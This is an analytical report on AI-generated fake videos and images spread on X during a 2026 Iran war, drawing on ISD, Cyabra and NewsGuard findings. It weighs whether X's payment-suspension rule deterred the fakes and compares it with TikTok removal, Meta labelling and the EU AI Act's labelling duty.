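The story of the captured soldiers probably spread later. eWeek's *AI War Propaganda?* (2026) reported that pictures of "Delta Force troops" in Iranian custody began spreading on X and Facebook on 5 March, with captions in English, Arabic, Spanish and French. The pictures carried the small sparkle that Google's Gemini adds to its images, and a man in the background of one appeared to have three arms. Bier's rule covered videos, so it did not apply to these pictures.

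Recycled footage also kept circulating, and the rule didn't cover that either. By 9 March the fact-checking organization Full Fact had tracked at least seven AI-generated or AI-enhanced images of the conflict and more than a dozen miscaptioned videos, according to eWeek. Footage that supposedly showed an attack on Tel Aviv was of a 2015 warehouse fire in China. People had already passed off the same footage as Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and Iran's missile attacks on Israel in 2024.

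### Two networks with a billion views

The most detailed evidence from after the announcement is ISD's *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (15 April 2026). ISD found two groups of accounts on X promoting one another's posts, and named them BRICS4CLICKS and Verified4War.

Its analysts started with accounts that appeared in their "For You" timelines, where X's algorithm selects the posts. They recorded the accounts' names, creation dates, blue checks and locations by hand, then used monitoring software to see who reposted whom, which led them to more accounts. Finally, they added up views and looked for identical posts that several accounts had published within a short time.

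| 28 February to 27 March | BRICS4CLICKS | Verified4War |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts studied | 23 | 18 |
| Views | Over 772 million | Over 370 million |
| Reposts received | Over 3 million | About 410,000 |
| Share of the accounts' own reposts that promoted others in the network | 82% | 91% |
| Recent blue checks | Nearly two-thirds bought one since February | 82% got one in February or March |
| Apparent location | West Asia | Mostly South and Southeast Asia |

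Many of the accounts posed as news outlets. Four-fifths of the BRICS4CLICKS accounts changed their usernames at least once after the war began, often to names that sounded like broadcasters from Iran, Russia or China. Verified4War included supposed US military accounts and parodies of foreign leaders. Its main account, "Times of Iran News", had changed its name 69 times since 2021. The accounts' locations are less certain, because a VPN can disguise where a user is.

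ISD says BRICS4CLICKS averaged 27.6 million views a day "across roughly 900 posts". If that means 900 posts a day, as the equivalent figure for Verified4War does, each account posted about 39 times a day and the average post drew some 30,000 views. Verified4War accounts each posted only about four times a day, but their posts averaged 185,000 views. "Times of Iran News" alone accounted for about 40% of Verified4War's views.

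The repost shares of 82% and 91% are good evidence of coordination, but they don't explain the size of the audience. Verified4War accounts reposted "Times of Iran News" nearly 300 times, which was 35% of their reposts, so they made only about 860 reposts in total. Almost all of the 410,000 reposts the network received must therefore have come from outside the 18 accounts.

Some of those may have come from fake accounts, since ISD thinks the networks probably inflated their popularity. ISD attributes their reach mainly to X's algorithm and help from prominent users. Accounts with more than 50,000 followers shared or replied to BRICS4CLICKS posts over 2,000 times. These accounts included the Iranian embassies in South Africa and Australia and Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's representative to international organizations in Vienna. ISD found no other sign that a government was behind either network.

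### How much of the billion was AI video

The billion views cover everything the accounts posted, not just AI videos. The most viewed BRICS4CLICKS post named the countries whose ships could pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Verified4War's most viewed post repeated a rumour that Netanyahu was dead. Its posts on that subject drew more than 43 million views, about 12% of the network's total. About 200 BRICS4CLICKS posts mentioned the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and drew 17.7 million views.

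ISD doesn't give a total view count for AI videos. It reports a separate figure for only one, which had just over 11 million views, or about 1.4% of the BRICS4CLICKS total. The true share of views for AI videos must be higher, because others also drew millions, but it can't be calculated from the published numbers.

The billion-view figure reached the public before the study did, without this qualification. On 2 April, ISD's *Iran war highlights dangers of AI-generated media* (2026), summarizing an Associated Press report, said that roughly two dozen accounts were circulating AI-generated content and that "these posts" had gained more than a billion views. This wording suggests that AI fakes drew the billion views, which the full study does not show.

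### Labelled and unlabelled videos

The video with 11 million views came from a BRICS4CLICKS account called "News Now" and showed an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. It was labeled as AI-generated, but other AI videos from the same network had no label, including ones of American soldiers in Iranian captivity, US jets being shot down and damage to Israeli cities. ISD saw this as a sign that X was enforcing its new policy inconsistently.

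ISD doesn't say who added the label to the Tel Aviv video. If the poster did, the video complied with Bier's rule and could still earn money. If X added it, as X had begun doing for some posts by 24 March, X detected that video but not the others, perhaps because they had lost their metadata. The labelled video still became one of the network's most viewed posts, though it might have drawn even more views without the label.

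The unlabelled videos are the kind Bier described, but they broke the rule only if the accounts that posted them were in Creator Revenue Sharing. Neither ISD nor AFP established that any of them were.

At least some of the accounts would have easily met X's audience requirement. The average BRICS4CLICKS account had about 34 million views in four weeks, enough to reach the 5 million threshold in just over four days if nearly all were organic. Many also had the necessary subscription. ISD doesn't report whether they met the other conditions or had applied.

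So many premium accounts posted these videos that it would be surprising if none was in the programme. People very probably kept breaking the rule, and X didn't catch all of them in time to label their posts. It's less clear that X failed to punish them, because it could have stopped their payments without adding a label or telling anyone.

ISD could not tell whether the networks wanted money or influence, and estimates of their earnings don't settle the question. If all 23 BRICS4CLICKS accounts were in the programme and a tenth of their views came from verified users, each would have earned 27 to 40 dollars over the four weeks at Graham's rate. At the rates Light reported to Fortune for views of any kind, each would have earned about 1,000 to 3,400 dollars. The lower estimate would be little reward for 39 posts a day, but the higher one would be a good income in much of the world.

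### The accounts X removed

By the time ISD published its study, X had taken down many of the accounts in both networks, including "Times of Iran News". ISD couldn't tell whether X knew the accounts belonged to networks. New accounts had been joining both networks while X removed others.

X may have had several reasons to remove the accounts. Its rules also prohibit impersonation, and some of the accounts posed as news organizations or parts of the US military. Bier's rule stops payments but leaves the account online, so the removals are not evidence that X was applying it. The removals did more to limit the fakes than the rule could have, since removed accounts can't post, but they came after the networks had drawn their billion views.

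### Why the counts don't form a trend

Several other organizations counted fakes during the first month. The Israeli company Cyabra, which sells tools for detecting fake accounts, examined pro-Iranian content on four platforms from 28 February to 7 March. Its *The AI Propaganda War* (2026) reported 145 million views, 72% of them on TikTok, 18% on Facebook, 9.8% on X and 0.2% on Instagram. Cyabra's *How Iran Used AI to Fight a War Online* added a second investigation, which ran to 23 March and covered 47 fake accounts. The Decoder reported that the New York Times had found more than 110 different AI fakes on X, TikTok and Facebook in the war's first two weeks. AFP reported NewsGuard's early count for X, and Al-Monitor (2026) also carried AFP's report.

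| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | To 4 March | Visuals on X that exaggerated Iran's strength | 21.9 million views |
| Cyabra | 28 February to 7 March | Pro-Iranian content on four platforms | 145 million views, about 14 million on X |
| New York Times | First two weeks | Different AI fakes on three platforms | More than 110 fakes |
| Cyabra, second investigation | To 23 March | Anti-American posts by 47 fake accounts | Over 40 million views |
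| ISD | 28 February to 27 March | All posts by 41 accounts on X | Over 1.1 billion views |

NewsGuard counted misleading visuals over five days, while ISD counted every post by particular accounts over four weeks, so the fiftyfold difference between the first and last rows doesn't measure growth in fakes on X since the rule. Even between the two earliest counts, Cyabra found fewer views on X in eight days than NewsGuard had found in five, presumably because they were looking for different posts.

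ISD's numbers also give reason to doubt that Cyabra's figure for X covers all the pro-Iranian content there. ISD's two networks averaged a combined 41 million or so views a day. Even if they drew only a tenth of that in the first week, they would have passed 30 million views in eight days, more than twice what Cyabra found on all of X. The 9.8% is therefore better read as X's share of the campaign that Cyabra identified.

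Cyabra's second investigation, *How Iran Uses AI-Generated Content* (2026), located this new wave of videos on TikTok and Facebook and didn't mention X. This isn't strong evidence that the rule made people move away from X, because TikTok and Facebook already accounted for 90% of the views in the first investigation, which covered four days before the announcement's first full day in effect and four days after it. ISD also found plenty of similar propaganda on X throughout March.

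The subject of the fakes also changed. Early ones mostly showed successful Iranian strikes and powerful Iranian weapons, while later ones showed American military funerals, soldiers in distress and children grieving for parents. A search for "Tel Aviv" and "missile" would find many of the early fakes but almost none of the later ones, so a researcher who used the same keywords all month could record a drop in fakes that had nothing to do with X's rule.

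### Before and after 3 March

No published study appears to compare the number of undisclosed AI war videos on X before and after the rule, or to compare X with another platform over both periods. The counts by the New York Times, Cyabra and ISD all begin before 3 March and end after it, but none gives separate totals for each period. Silverman and Mantzarlis counted only notes published before the announcement.

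Brookings came closest to measuring the rule's effect when it searched Community Notes for words connected with AI, but it did not set out to test the rule, and the monthly pattern does not isolate the rule's effect. Notes that mentioned AI were already increasing before the war, with surges after the terrorist attack at Bondi Beach in Australia and after violence connected with US immigration enforcement in Minnesota. The Brookings figure for the share of notes that mentioned AI covers two months, so it can't isolate a change on one day in March.

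*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) examined more than 86,000 notes on misleading videos on X, from a collection that ended in January 2026. Of these notes, 12.8% concerned AI-generated videos and 75.6% concerned real footage with a misleading caption. But notes about AI videos had been rising quickly, with spikes after the release of new video generators such as Sora 2 and Veo 3.1. X's rule could therefore have prevented some fakes while the total number of fakes still rose.

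The same counts before and after the rule could reflect no reduction or a large one, depending on how many videos people would have posted without it. Suppose people posted 1,000 undisclosed AI war videos a day before the rule and 1,200 a day afterwards. If the number would have stayed at 1,000 without the rule, the rule did not reduce it. If it would have reached 2,000 as more people learned to make the videos, the rule prevented 800 a day, or 40%.

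Researchers also have very little wartime data from before the rule to compare against. The war was only three full days old when Bier announced the rule, and those days were hardly typical. The number of fakes might have fallen in the following weeks simply because readers lost interest, or risen because Iran struck a new target.

Even a careful count of Community Notes could be a misleading measure of how many AI war videos were circulating. Volunteers had more reason to write a note about such a video once a note could cost its creator three months' income, so the number of notes might have increased while the number of videos fell.

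Missing posts could cause the opposite error. Chrysidis and colleagues had to leave out posts that users had deleted or that came from suspended accounts. Someone using the same method in May to collect posts from March would find much less from BRICS4CLICKS and Verified4War than people saw at the time. Fakes would seem to have become rarer under the rule, even though people had watched them before X removed the accounts.

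The AFP and ISD samples have a different weakness. AFP's fact-checkers were looking for fakes, and ISD found its first accounts in feeds that X's algorithm had filled with popular posts. These are sensible ways to find examples, but they can't show what proportion of all war videos were fake or identify creators who read Bier's announcement and decided not to post.

A better study would compare accounts that stood to lose payments with similar accounts that did not. Suppose creators in the programme posted 200 undisclosed AI war videos daily before the rule and 180 after it, while premium accounts outside the programme went from 100 to 150. If the paid creators' output would otherwise also have grown by half, to 300, then the rule cut it by 40%, although a before-and-after count would show a fall of only 10%.

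This comparison would still have problems. Accounts outside the programme might be posting heavily to reach the threshold for joining it, and paid creators might switch to AI photos, which the rule doesn't cover. Other paid creators might keep posting the same videos with a label, so a researcher would need to count labelled videos separately. The researcher would also need to know which accounts X was paying to divide them into the two groups, and X doesn't publish that list.

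## Whether losing payments deters fakes, and what other measures would do

Counts of fakes can't show whether the rule worked, so the case for it has to rest on creators' incentives. On the day X announced the rule, Bier said that "99%" of the accounts spreading AI war videos were trying to "game monetization", BBC Verify reported. If he was right, cutting off the money would remove almost all of these accounts' reason to post the videos. Mantzarlis told Chopra and colleagues that the rule was "a reasonable countermeasure" because in principle it weakened the incentive, though he expected problems in carrying it out.

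The rule also suits videos that can be made quickly and in large numbers. Victoire Rio, who runs the technology policy group What To Fix, told BBC Verify that the route from AI tool to social media "can now be almost fully automated". Suspending payments stops an account's later videos from earning too, while deleting one video does little to discourage someone whose software will post another within a minute. A mistake also does less damage than it would if X deleted posts. Someone who filmed a real strike might lose three months' income, which is serious, but people could still see the video.

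### The 99 percent claim

Bier published nothing to support the figure, and he may have meant only "almost all". He didn't say how many accounts X had examined, how it had found them or how anyone had worked out what their owners wanted. X did not answer BBC Verify's questions about the payment programme.

Even an honest count could mislead. X can judge the motives only of the people it catches, and those who run many accounts for profit may be easier to catch than a lone enthusiast. They are also counted once for each account, so the man with 31 hacked accounts, whom X found that night, would make up almost a third of a sample of 100. The percentage also measures accounts rather than views, so a few political accounts with huge audiences could do much of the harm while barely affecting it.

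Outsiders who studied such accounts were much less sure about motive. ISD followed 41 of them for a month and could not tell whether money or ideology drove the two networks. Most had recently bought Premium, which an account needs for payouts, but Premium's blue check also helps a fake news outlet look real. One network posted questions such as "do you support Iran becoming a nuclear state", and at least five of these drew more than 1,000 replies. This looks like an attempt to earn payouts, but X had stopped paying for replies in January, according to PPC Land's *X doubles creator revenue pool and offers $1M for top article*. Replies could still have helped a post reach more people, or made the account look popular.

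In a second article for PolitiFact, Tuquero (2026) collected similarly mixed views. Max Lesser of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, had seen accounts in India and Pakistan spreading false claims about the war, and said some appeared to be earning money from them. Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights organization Witness found it hard to know why other accounts were using AI to spread the Iranian regime's narratives. They might belong to sincere supporters or to contractors, whose pay doesn't come from X.

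It is plausible that most of these accounts wanted payouts, but no public evidence shows that the share is as high as 99%. The rule's success depends on whether it is that high more than Bier's announcement suggested.

### When the threat is large enough

A creator who cares only about money will leave a fake unposted if

p × L > G,

where p is the chance that X catches the creator, L is the income that a suspension would take away and G is what the fake would earn.

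Suppose X pays 10 dollars per million verified impressions, the middle of Graham's estimate. An account earns 200 dollars a month from honest posts, so a 90-day suspension would cost it 600 dollars. A fake that got 5 million verified impressions would earn it 50 dollars. The expected loss is larger than that gain if p, the chance of being caught, is above 50 ÷ 600, or about 8.3%. If X also withholds the 50 dollars when it catches the fake, the threshold falls to 50 ÷ 650, or about 7.7%.

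Graham's rate is uncertain, but it doesn't affect this result. At that rate, the fake needs 5 million verified impressions to earn 50 dollars, and the account needs 60 million to earn 600 dollars over three months. The fake would earn about 8% of the account's three-month earnings whatever X pays per million, provided it pays the same rate for both.

To earn 50 dollars, a fake would also need 50 million views if one view in ten comes from a paying subscriber. That is far more than any single post ISD describes. The table adds some more likely cases, all with invented accounts and the same two assumptions.

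| Account | Honest income over 90 days | What the fake earns | Chance of being caught that deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established, with a fake that gets 50 million views | 600 dollars | 50 dollars | Above 8.3% |
| Established, with a fake that gets 2 million views | 600 dollars | 2 dollars | Above 0.3% |
| Small, with a fake that gets 2 million views | 60 dollars | 2 dollars | Above 3.3% |
| In the programme, but earns only from fakes | Nothing | Any amount | None |

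These thresholds are low for anyone with an honest income. Even before the rule, 22% of the AI fakes in Mantzarlis's sample had a helpful note. If the sample missed as many fakes as it included, and none of the missed ones had a helpful note, the true share was 11%, which still exceeds every threshold in the table except the impossible one. In theory, an established creator should therefore not risk $600 to gain $2.

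This assumes that X acts on the notes and that creators believe it will. Without enforcement figures from X, someone considering posting a fake has very little basis for estimating p. If they think the rule is only for publicity, they will put p at zero, and the 600 dollars won't deter them.

Payment rules at Meta, which owns Facebook, did not keep a fake war video off a page that could earn money. Under Meta's existing policies, content flagged as misinformation might not earn money, and posts about conflict and damaged property had limited earnings. In June 2025, during the earlier war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page with 161,000 followers posted an AI video of Haifa in ruins. The page was eligible for Stars, one of Meta's payment schemes, according to *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, a ruling by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. The ruling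 does not say whether the page earned anything, and one page proves little about such rules in general. But Meta investigated the people behind the page only after the Board asked, so until then they had little reason to fear a penalty.

### Accounts with nothing to lose

The last row of the table shows the rule's main weakness. The threat of losing 600 dollars deters fakes only if that money would have come from honest posts. If an account earns its 200 dollars a month entirely from fakes, its owner loses as much by giving them up as by being suspended, and the loss is certain and comes sooner. The owner therefore earns the most by continuing to post fakes until X catches the account.

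X can still cut that person's income by catching them. If each fake has an independent 5% chance of being caught, someone who posts one a day has a 79% chance of having their payments suspended within 30 days. On average, it would take 20 fakes to catch them. This is useful because it stops payments to people X has caught, but it doesn't deter them beforehand. The account can also keep posting if its owner has a reason other than money.

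A new account outside the programme has no payout to lose either, and a hacker who takes over an established account risks only the owner's income.

Screening accounts before their first payment works better against these people than threatening them afterwards. The Publish Press' *MrBeast's Viral TikTok Explained* described X's switch to an application-only programme as an attempt to crack down on aggregators and AI accounts earning money. A rejected applicant gains nothing from the next fake, even if the chance of being caught is small. For this to work, X would have to check applicants' past posts, and it has not said how closely it does so.

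### How much money there was to take away

The larger of ISD's two networks had 772 million views in four weeks. At Graham's rate of 8 to 12 dollars per million, it would have earned about 6,200 to 9,300 dollars if every view came from a paying subscriber, 620 to 930 dollars if one in ten did, and 62 to 93 dollars if one in a hundred did. The lowest estimate is possible because so few users subscribe.

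Even these sums include posts without AI and assume that X was paying every account. At one view in ten and 900 posts a day, each post would have earned 2 to 4 cents.

Graham's rate and Bier's 99% are hard to reconcile, because people don't usually run 23 accounts around the clock to split 900 dollars. The rate may be too low, as some creators' own reports suggest. The operators may also have expected much more than they got, or wanted money from another source, such as selling accounts once they had an audience. X lets any account collect tips in cash or cryptocurrency, and the March rule doesn't affect those.

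Small earnings make a poster easier to deter if they post fakes for money and also have an honest income to protect. Someone who gets 2 dollars for a fake will give it up if posting it puts that income at even a small risk. Losing the 2 dollars would not stop someone who posts for other reasons.

### People the rule can't reach

Researchers told Chopra and colleagues that even strict enforcement would miss a vast number of users who were never in the programme. This is a fair criticism of how much the rule can achieve, but less so of the rule itself, because X can only withhold payments from people it pays.

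Governments are the clearest example of posters that losing payments would not deter. On the first day of the war, Iran's embassy in Austria posted a picture of a child's bloodstained backpack and linked it to the strike on the Minab school. The strike was real but the picture was AI-generated, Tuquero reports. The embassy wanted to influence what people believed about the war, and would have wanted to whatever X paid.

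Losing payments also does not deter covert propagandists, who are not posting for X's fortnightly payouts. Researchers at Clemson University identified about 60 accounts on X, Instagram and Bluesky linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Some posed as Latina women from Texas and California, others as people from the British Isles. They spent months building these identities and gained followers by posting about immigration or Scottish independence. After 28 February they switched to messages that supported the regime.

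Some Iranian accounts had been paying X instead of being paid by it. The Tech Transparency Project's *Iranian Officials Get Premium Treatment on X Amid Protester Crackdown*, published on 12 February, about two weeks before the war, identified more than two dozen blue-check accounts belonging to Iranian officials, agencies and state media. They included the accounts of the head of the judiciary, Gholamhossein Mohseni-Ejei, and the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi. Two belonged to the Tehran Times, which later posted the fake satellite picture of an American base.

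The group, a watchdog that investigates technology companies, argued that X was probably taking subscription fees from people under US sanctions. A US sanctions exemption lets companies offer social media to Iran's government only if the service is publicly available and free. X's policies also bar sanctioned users from buying its paid services. The group called taking the fees a potential violation, and the US Treasury would not comment on the specific findings.

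X did not reply to the group. But after Wired sent X five of the accounts, X removed the checks from four, and within days 16 accounts had lost theirs. Engadget's *X could be breaching US sanctions on Iran, watchdog warns* reported that on 12 March the group pointed to another check, on a new account for Iran's new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei.

In 2024, X had similarly removed all the check marks mentioned in an earlier report by the group within hours of its release, according to IANS's *Elon Musk's X provides premium, paid services to terrorist groups*. X said then that some accounts could show a check mark without receiving any service covered by sanctions. That may also be true of some accounts in the 2026 report. Still, X seems to have acted mainly when outsiders identified the accounts.

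A 90-day suspension of payments doesn't threaten these accounts, because X doesn't pay creators in Iran. Premium gave them a badge, longer posts and videos beyond the usual limit of 140 seconds. X could have taken those away by refusing their subscriptions, which would have been a stronger measure against this group than the March rule.

Creators whom X does pay can also easily avoid the March rule by switching to AI photos, old footage or video-game clips, none of which it covers. If every deterred creator did this, the number of AI videos would fall, but viewers would be no better informed.

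### One fake video, four responses

The fakes that circulated in March included unlabeled AI videos of American soldiers in Iranian captivity. If such a video gets 4 million views, 3 million of them before anyone confirms that it is fake, the platform can affect only the last million. The table compares its options at that point. The figures are invented, and the third row assumes that the platform halves the video's remaining audience.

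| Response | Later views with no warning | Cost if the video is real |
|---|---|---|
| Stop paying the poster | 1,000,000 | The poster loses income |
| Add a label | None, if every viewer notices it | Viewers disbelieve real footage |
| Reduce its reach | 500,000 | Fewer people see it, perhaps without the poster knowing |
| Remove it | None on that post | The evidence disappears from the platform |

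Stopping payments does nothing about this video, so it helps only if it deters the poster from posting another fake. The other three measures act on the video itself, but only after most of its viewers have seen it, and they do more harm when applied by mistake.

American law lets platforms decide whether to act against fake war videos. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields them from most liability for what their users post, as Sokhal explains in *Missiles That Never Flew*, a post for Vanderbilt Law School. BBC Verify asked TikTok and Meta in March whether they would copy X's payment penalty, and neither responded.

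YouTube also separates permission to post from permission to earn. *YouTube Explains Its AI Slop Policy* (McClure, 2026) reports that the platform allows AI-generated videos that follow its rules but does not pay every creator who makes them. A creator there could therefore lose income while the video stays up, much as on X.

### Removal

TikTok's written rules were the strictest. Its 2024 guidelines required a label on realistic AI content and banned fake "crisis events" even when labeled (TikTok, 2024). A 2025 revision replaced that phrase with a broader ban on content that misleads people "about matters of public importance", labeled or not, as MediaPost's *TikTok Takes Clearer Stance Against AI Misinformation* reported. The revision took effect in September 2025 and applied throughout the spring of the war. TikTok scheduled the next version for 24 September 2026, according to *Community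 Guidelines* (2026), a page that tracks changes to TikTok's terms.

Under the 2025 wording, the captured-soldiers video would have had to come down even with a label. But a ban's effect depends on enforcement, and TikTok still accounted for most of the views in the pro-Iranian campaign that Cyabra studied.

TikTok needs software to apply such a rule at scale. It reported using automated methods both to detect and to decide one misinformation case, according to *Statement of reason details*, an entry in the DSA Transparency Database, the EU's public record of moderation decisions. The advantage is speed, since a video removed in its first hour never gets most of those 4 million views.

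Removing suspected fakes can also take down legitimate videos. Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026) describes how TikTok took down the organization's video giving practical advice on avoiding misinformation about conflict in the Middle East. A well-known fact-checker can publicize such a mistake and post the advice elsewhere, but someone who films real captured soldiers on a phone may have no other copy and no easy way to complain. That video might be the first sign to the soldiers' families that they are alive, and might later be evidence of how their captors treated them.

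### Reduced reach

A platform can leave the video up and recommend it to fewer people. Investigators can still find it, so wrongly limiting real footage does less lasting harm than wrongly removing it. But the person who posted the footage may never learn that the platform limited its reach, and so wouldn't know to appeal.

Meta reduces the reach of false posts mainly when outside fact-checkers rate them false. In January 2025, it announced that it would replace this system in the United States with notes written by users, so fact-checkers' ratings would do little to slow the spread of a fake about American soldiers among American viewers.

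The Haifa video shows other ways the system can fail. Meta's software sent it to fact-checkers the day it was posted, but they never reviewed it, because Meta sends them more than they can handle. Six users reported the post a total of nine times, but no human at Meta looked at it. AFP had already rated a very similar video false, but Meta applies such ratings only to identical or nearly identical copies. The Oversight Board thought text added on top of the Haifa video may have prevented a match. The post had more than 700,000 views.

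### A label from the platform

The Oversight Board used that case to decide what Meta should do with AI war videos. Meta removes misinformation only if it is likely to contribute directly to imminent violence or physical harm. The Board agreed that the Haifa video did not meet that standard, but ruled that Meta should have labeled it "High Risk AI", a label for realistic fakes that could seriously deceive the public on an important matter.

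The captured-soldiers video probably wouldn't meet the threshold for removal either. Somebody could argue that it comes closer because it might provoke a revenge attack, but the Board wanted specific reasons to expect violence and found none in the Haifa case.

Getting the label onto the video is harder. At the time of the case, Meta could automatically add its ordinary "AI Info" label only to still images. For video, it relied on posters to disclose their use of AI, which someone pretending to report live from Haifa will not do. Only Meta's in-house policy teams could apply the stronger label, and they first looked at this post after the Board had chosen the case, when they thought it was too late for a label to matter.

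Meta also threatens to penalize users who don't disclose realistic AI video. It told the Board that it applies penalties only after repeated failures that reach its policy teams, and that the penalties can reduce a user's reach or suspend some account features. X at least announced the penalty for a violation in advance, which Meta had not done.

Even the stronger label doesn't make Meta recommend a video less, though people who try to share the post may see a warning first. Some Board members thought this too weak in wartime and wanted Meta to limit the spread of labelled videos as well. That would combine two of the measures in the table, along with the harm that mistakes in each can cause.

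The Board published its ruling on 10 March, a week after X's announcement, and Meta answered on 8 May. In *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, Mansour, the Board's co-chair, writes that Meta refused to write separate rules for AI-generated content and was still assessing whether to use the stronger labels more often and to publish its penalties. Mansour also notes that some earlier recommendations had been under assessment for more than two years.

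A platform that mistakenly labels real footage as AI-generated leaves it online but tells viewers not to believe it. The risk of real footage being disbelieved was already high in this war. Some people dismissed a genuine photograph of the burial site for the Minab victims as a fake, and Alimardani told Tuquero that saying something "looks AI-generated" had become an easy way to discredit real documentation. People would trust a platform's label more than a stranger's comment. Missing labels can also mislead, since viewers who see labels on some fakes may assume that an unlabelled fake is real.

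### The label that EU law requires

Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required people who use AI professionally to label the deepfakes they post. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* counts an activity as professional if a person regularly gains an economic benefit from it. Someone who made the captured-soldiers video would therefore have to label it if they regularly earned money from such posts, but not if they were a private user who made it for nothing.

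The EU distinguishes, much as X does, between people who earn from posting and people who don't. A draft from May would have gone further, requiring labels on privately made content that could influence political opinion once someone shared it on social media, according to heise online's *AI Transparency*. The final text, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), lists as exempt deepfakes that individuals make in a personal capacity and spread on social media.

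In other ways the law is broader and clearer than X's rule. It covers still images and audio as well as video. It also covers invented events that could plausibly have happened, such as the capture of these soldiers. It applies to people living outside the EU if they post a deepfake on the open internet and can foresee that Europeans will see it. The label must be visible when a viewer first sees the video, so adding one a day later or using only a hidden watermark is not enough.

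But the AI Act leaves a large gap because it binds only the person who used the AI tool. Someone who only spreads another person's video is not responsible under the Act, and the Commission merely encourages professionals in that position to tell viewers that it is AI-made. If 300 accounts upload the same fake, the Act may require only one of them to label it, while X's rule applies to every uploader in its payment programme.

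For the same reason, the labelling duty doesn't apply to the platform itself, although the platform may have duties under the Digital Services Act. That law requires very large platforms to reduce serious risks that their services create, and lists prominent marking of realistic fakes as one way to do so. This covers fakes made with any tool, so it could include a doctored video-game clip. But marking is one option among several, so the law doesn't oblige a platform to label each fake.

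Breaching the AI Act's labelling duty can bring a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and they seem very unlikely to trace an anonymous account on another continent over a video that earned 2 dollars. X can suspend that account's payments without knowing where its owner lives. Creators also don't have to label anything they generated before 2 August, so the law came too late for the fakes of the war's first month.

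The AI Act may help more by regulating the companies that make AI tools, which now have to mark what their systems generate. If the marks survive editing and copying, a platform could use them to label a video like the one of the captured soldiers, which got 4 million views, as soon as somebody uploads it.
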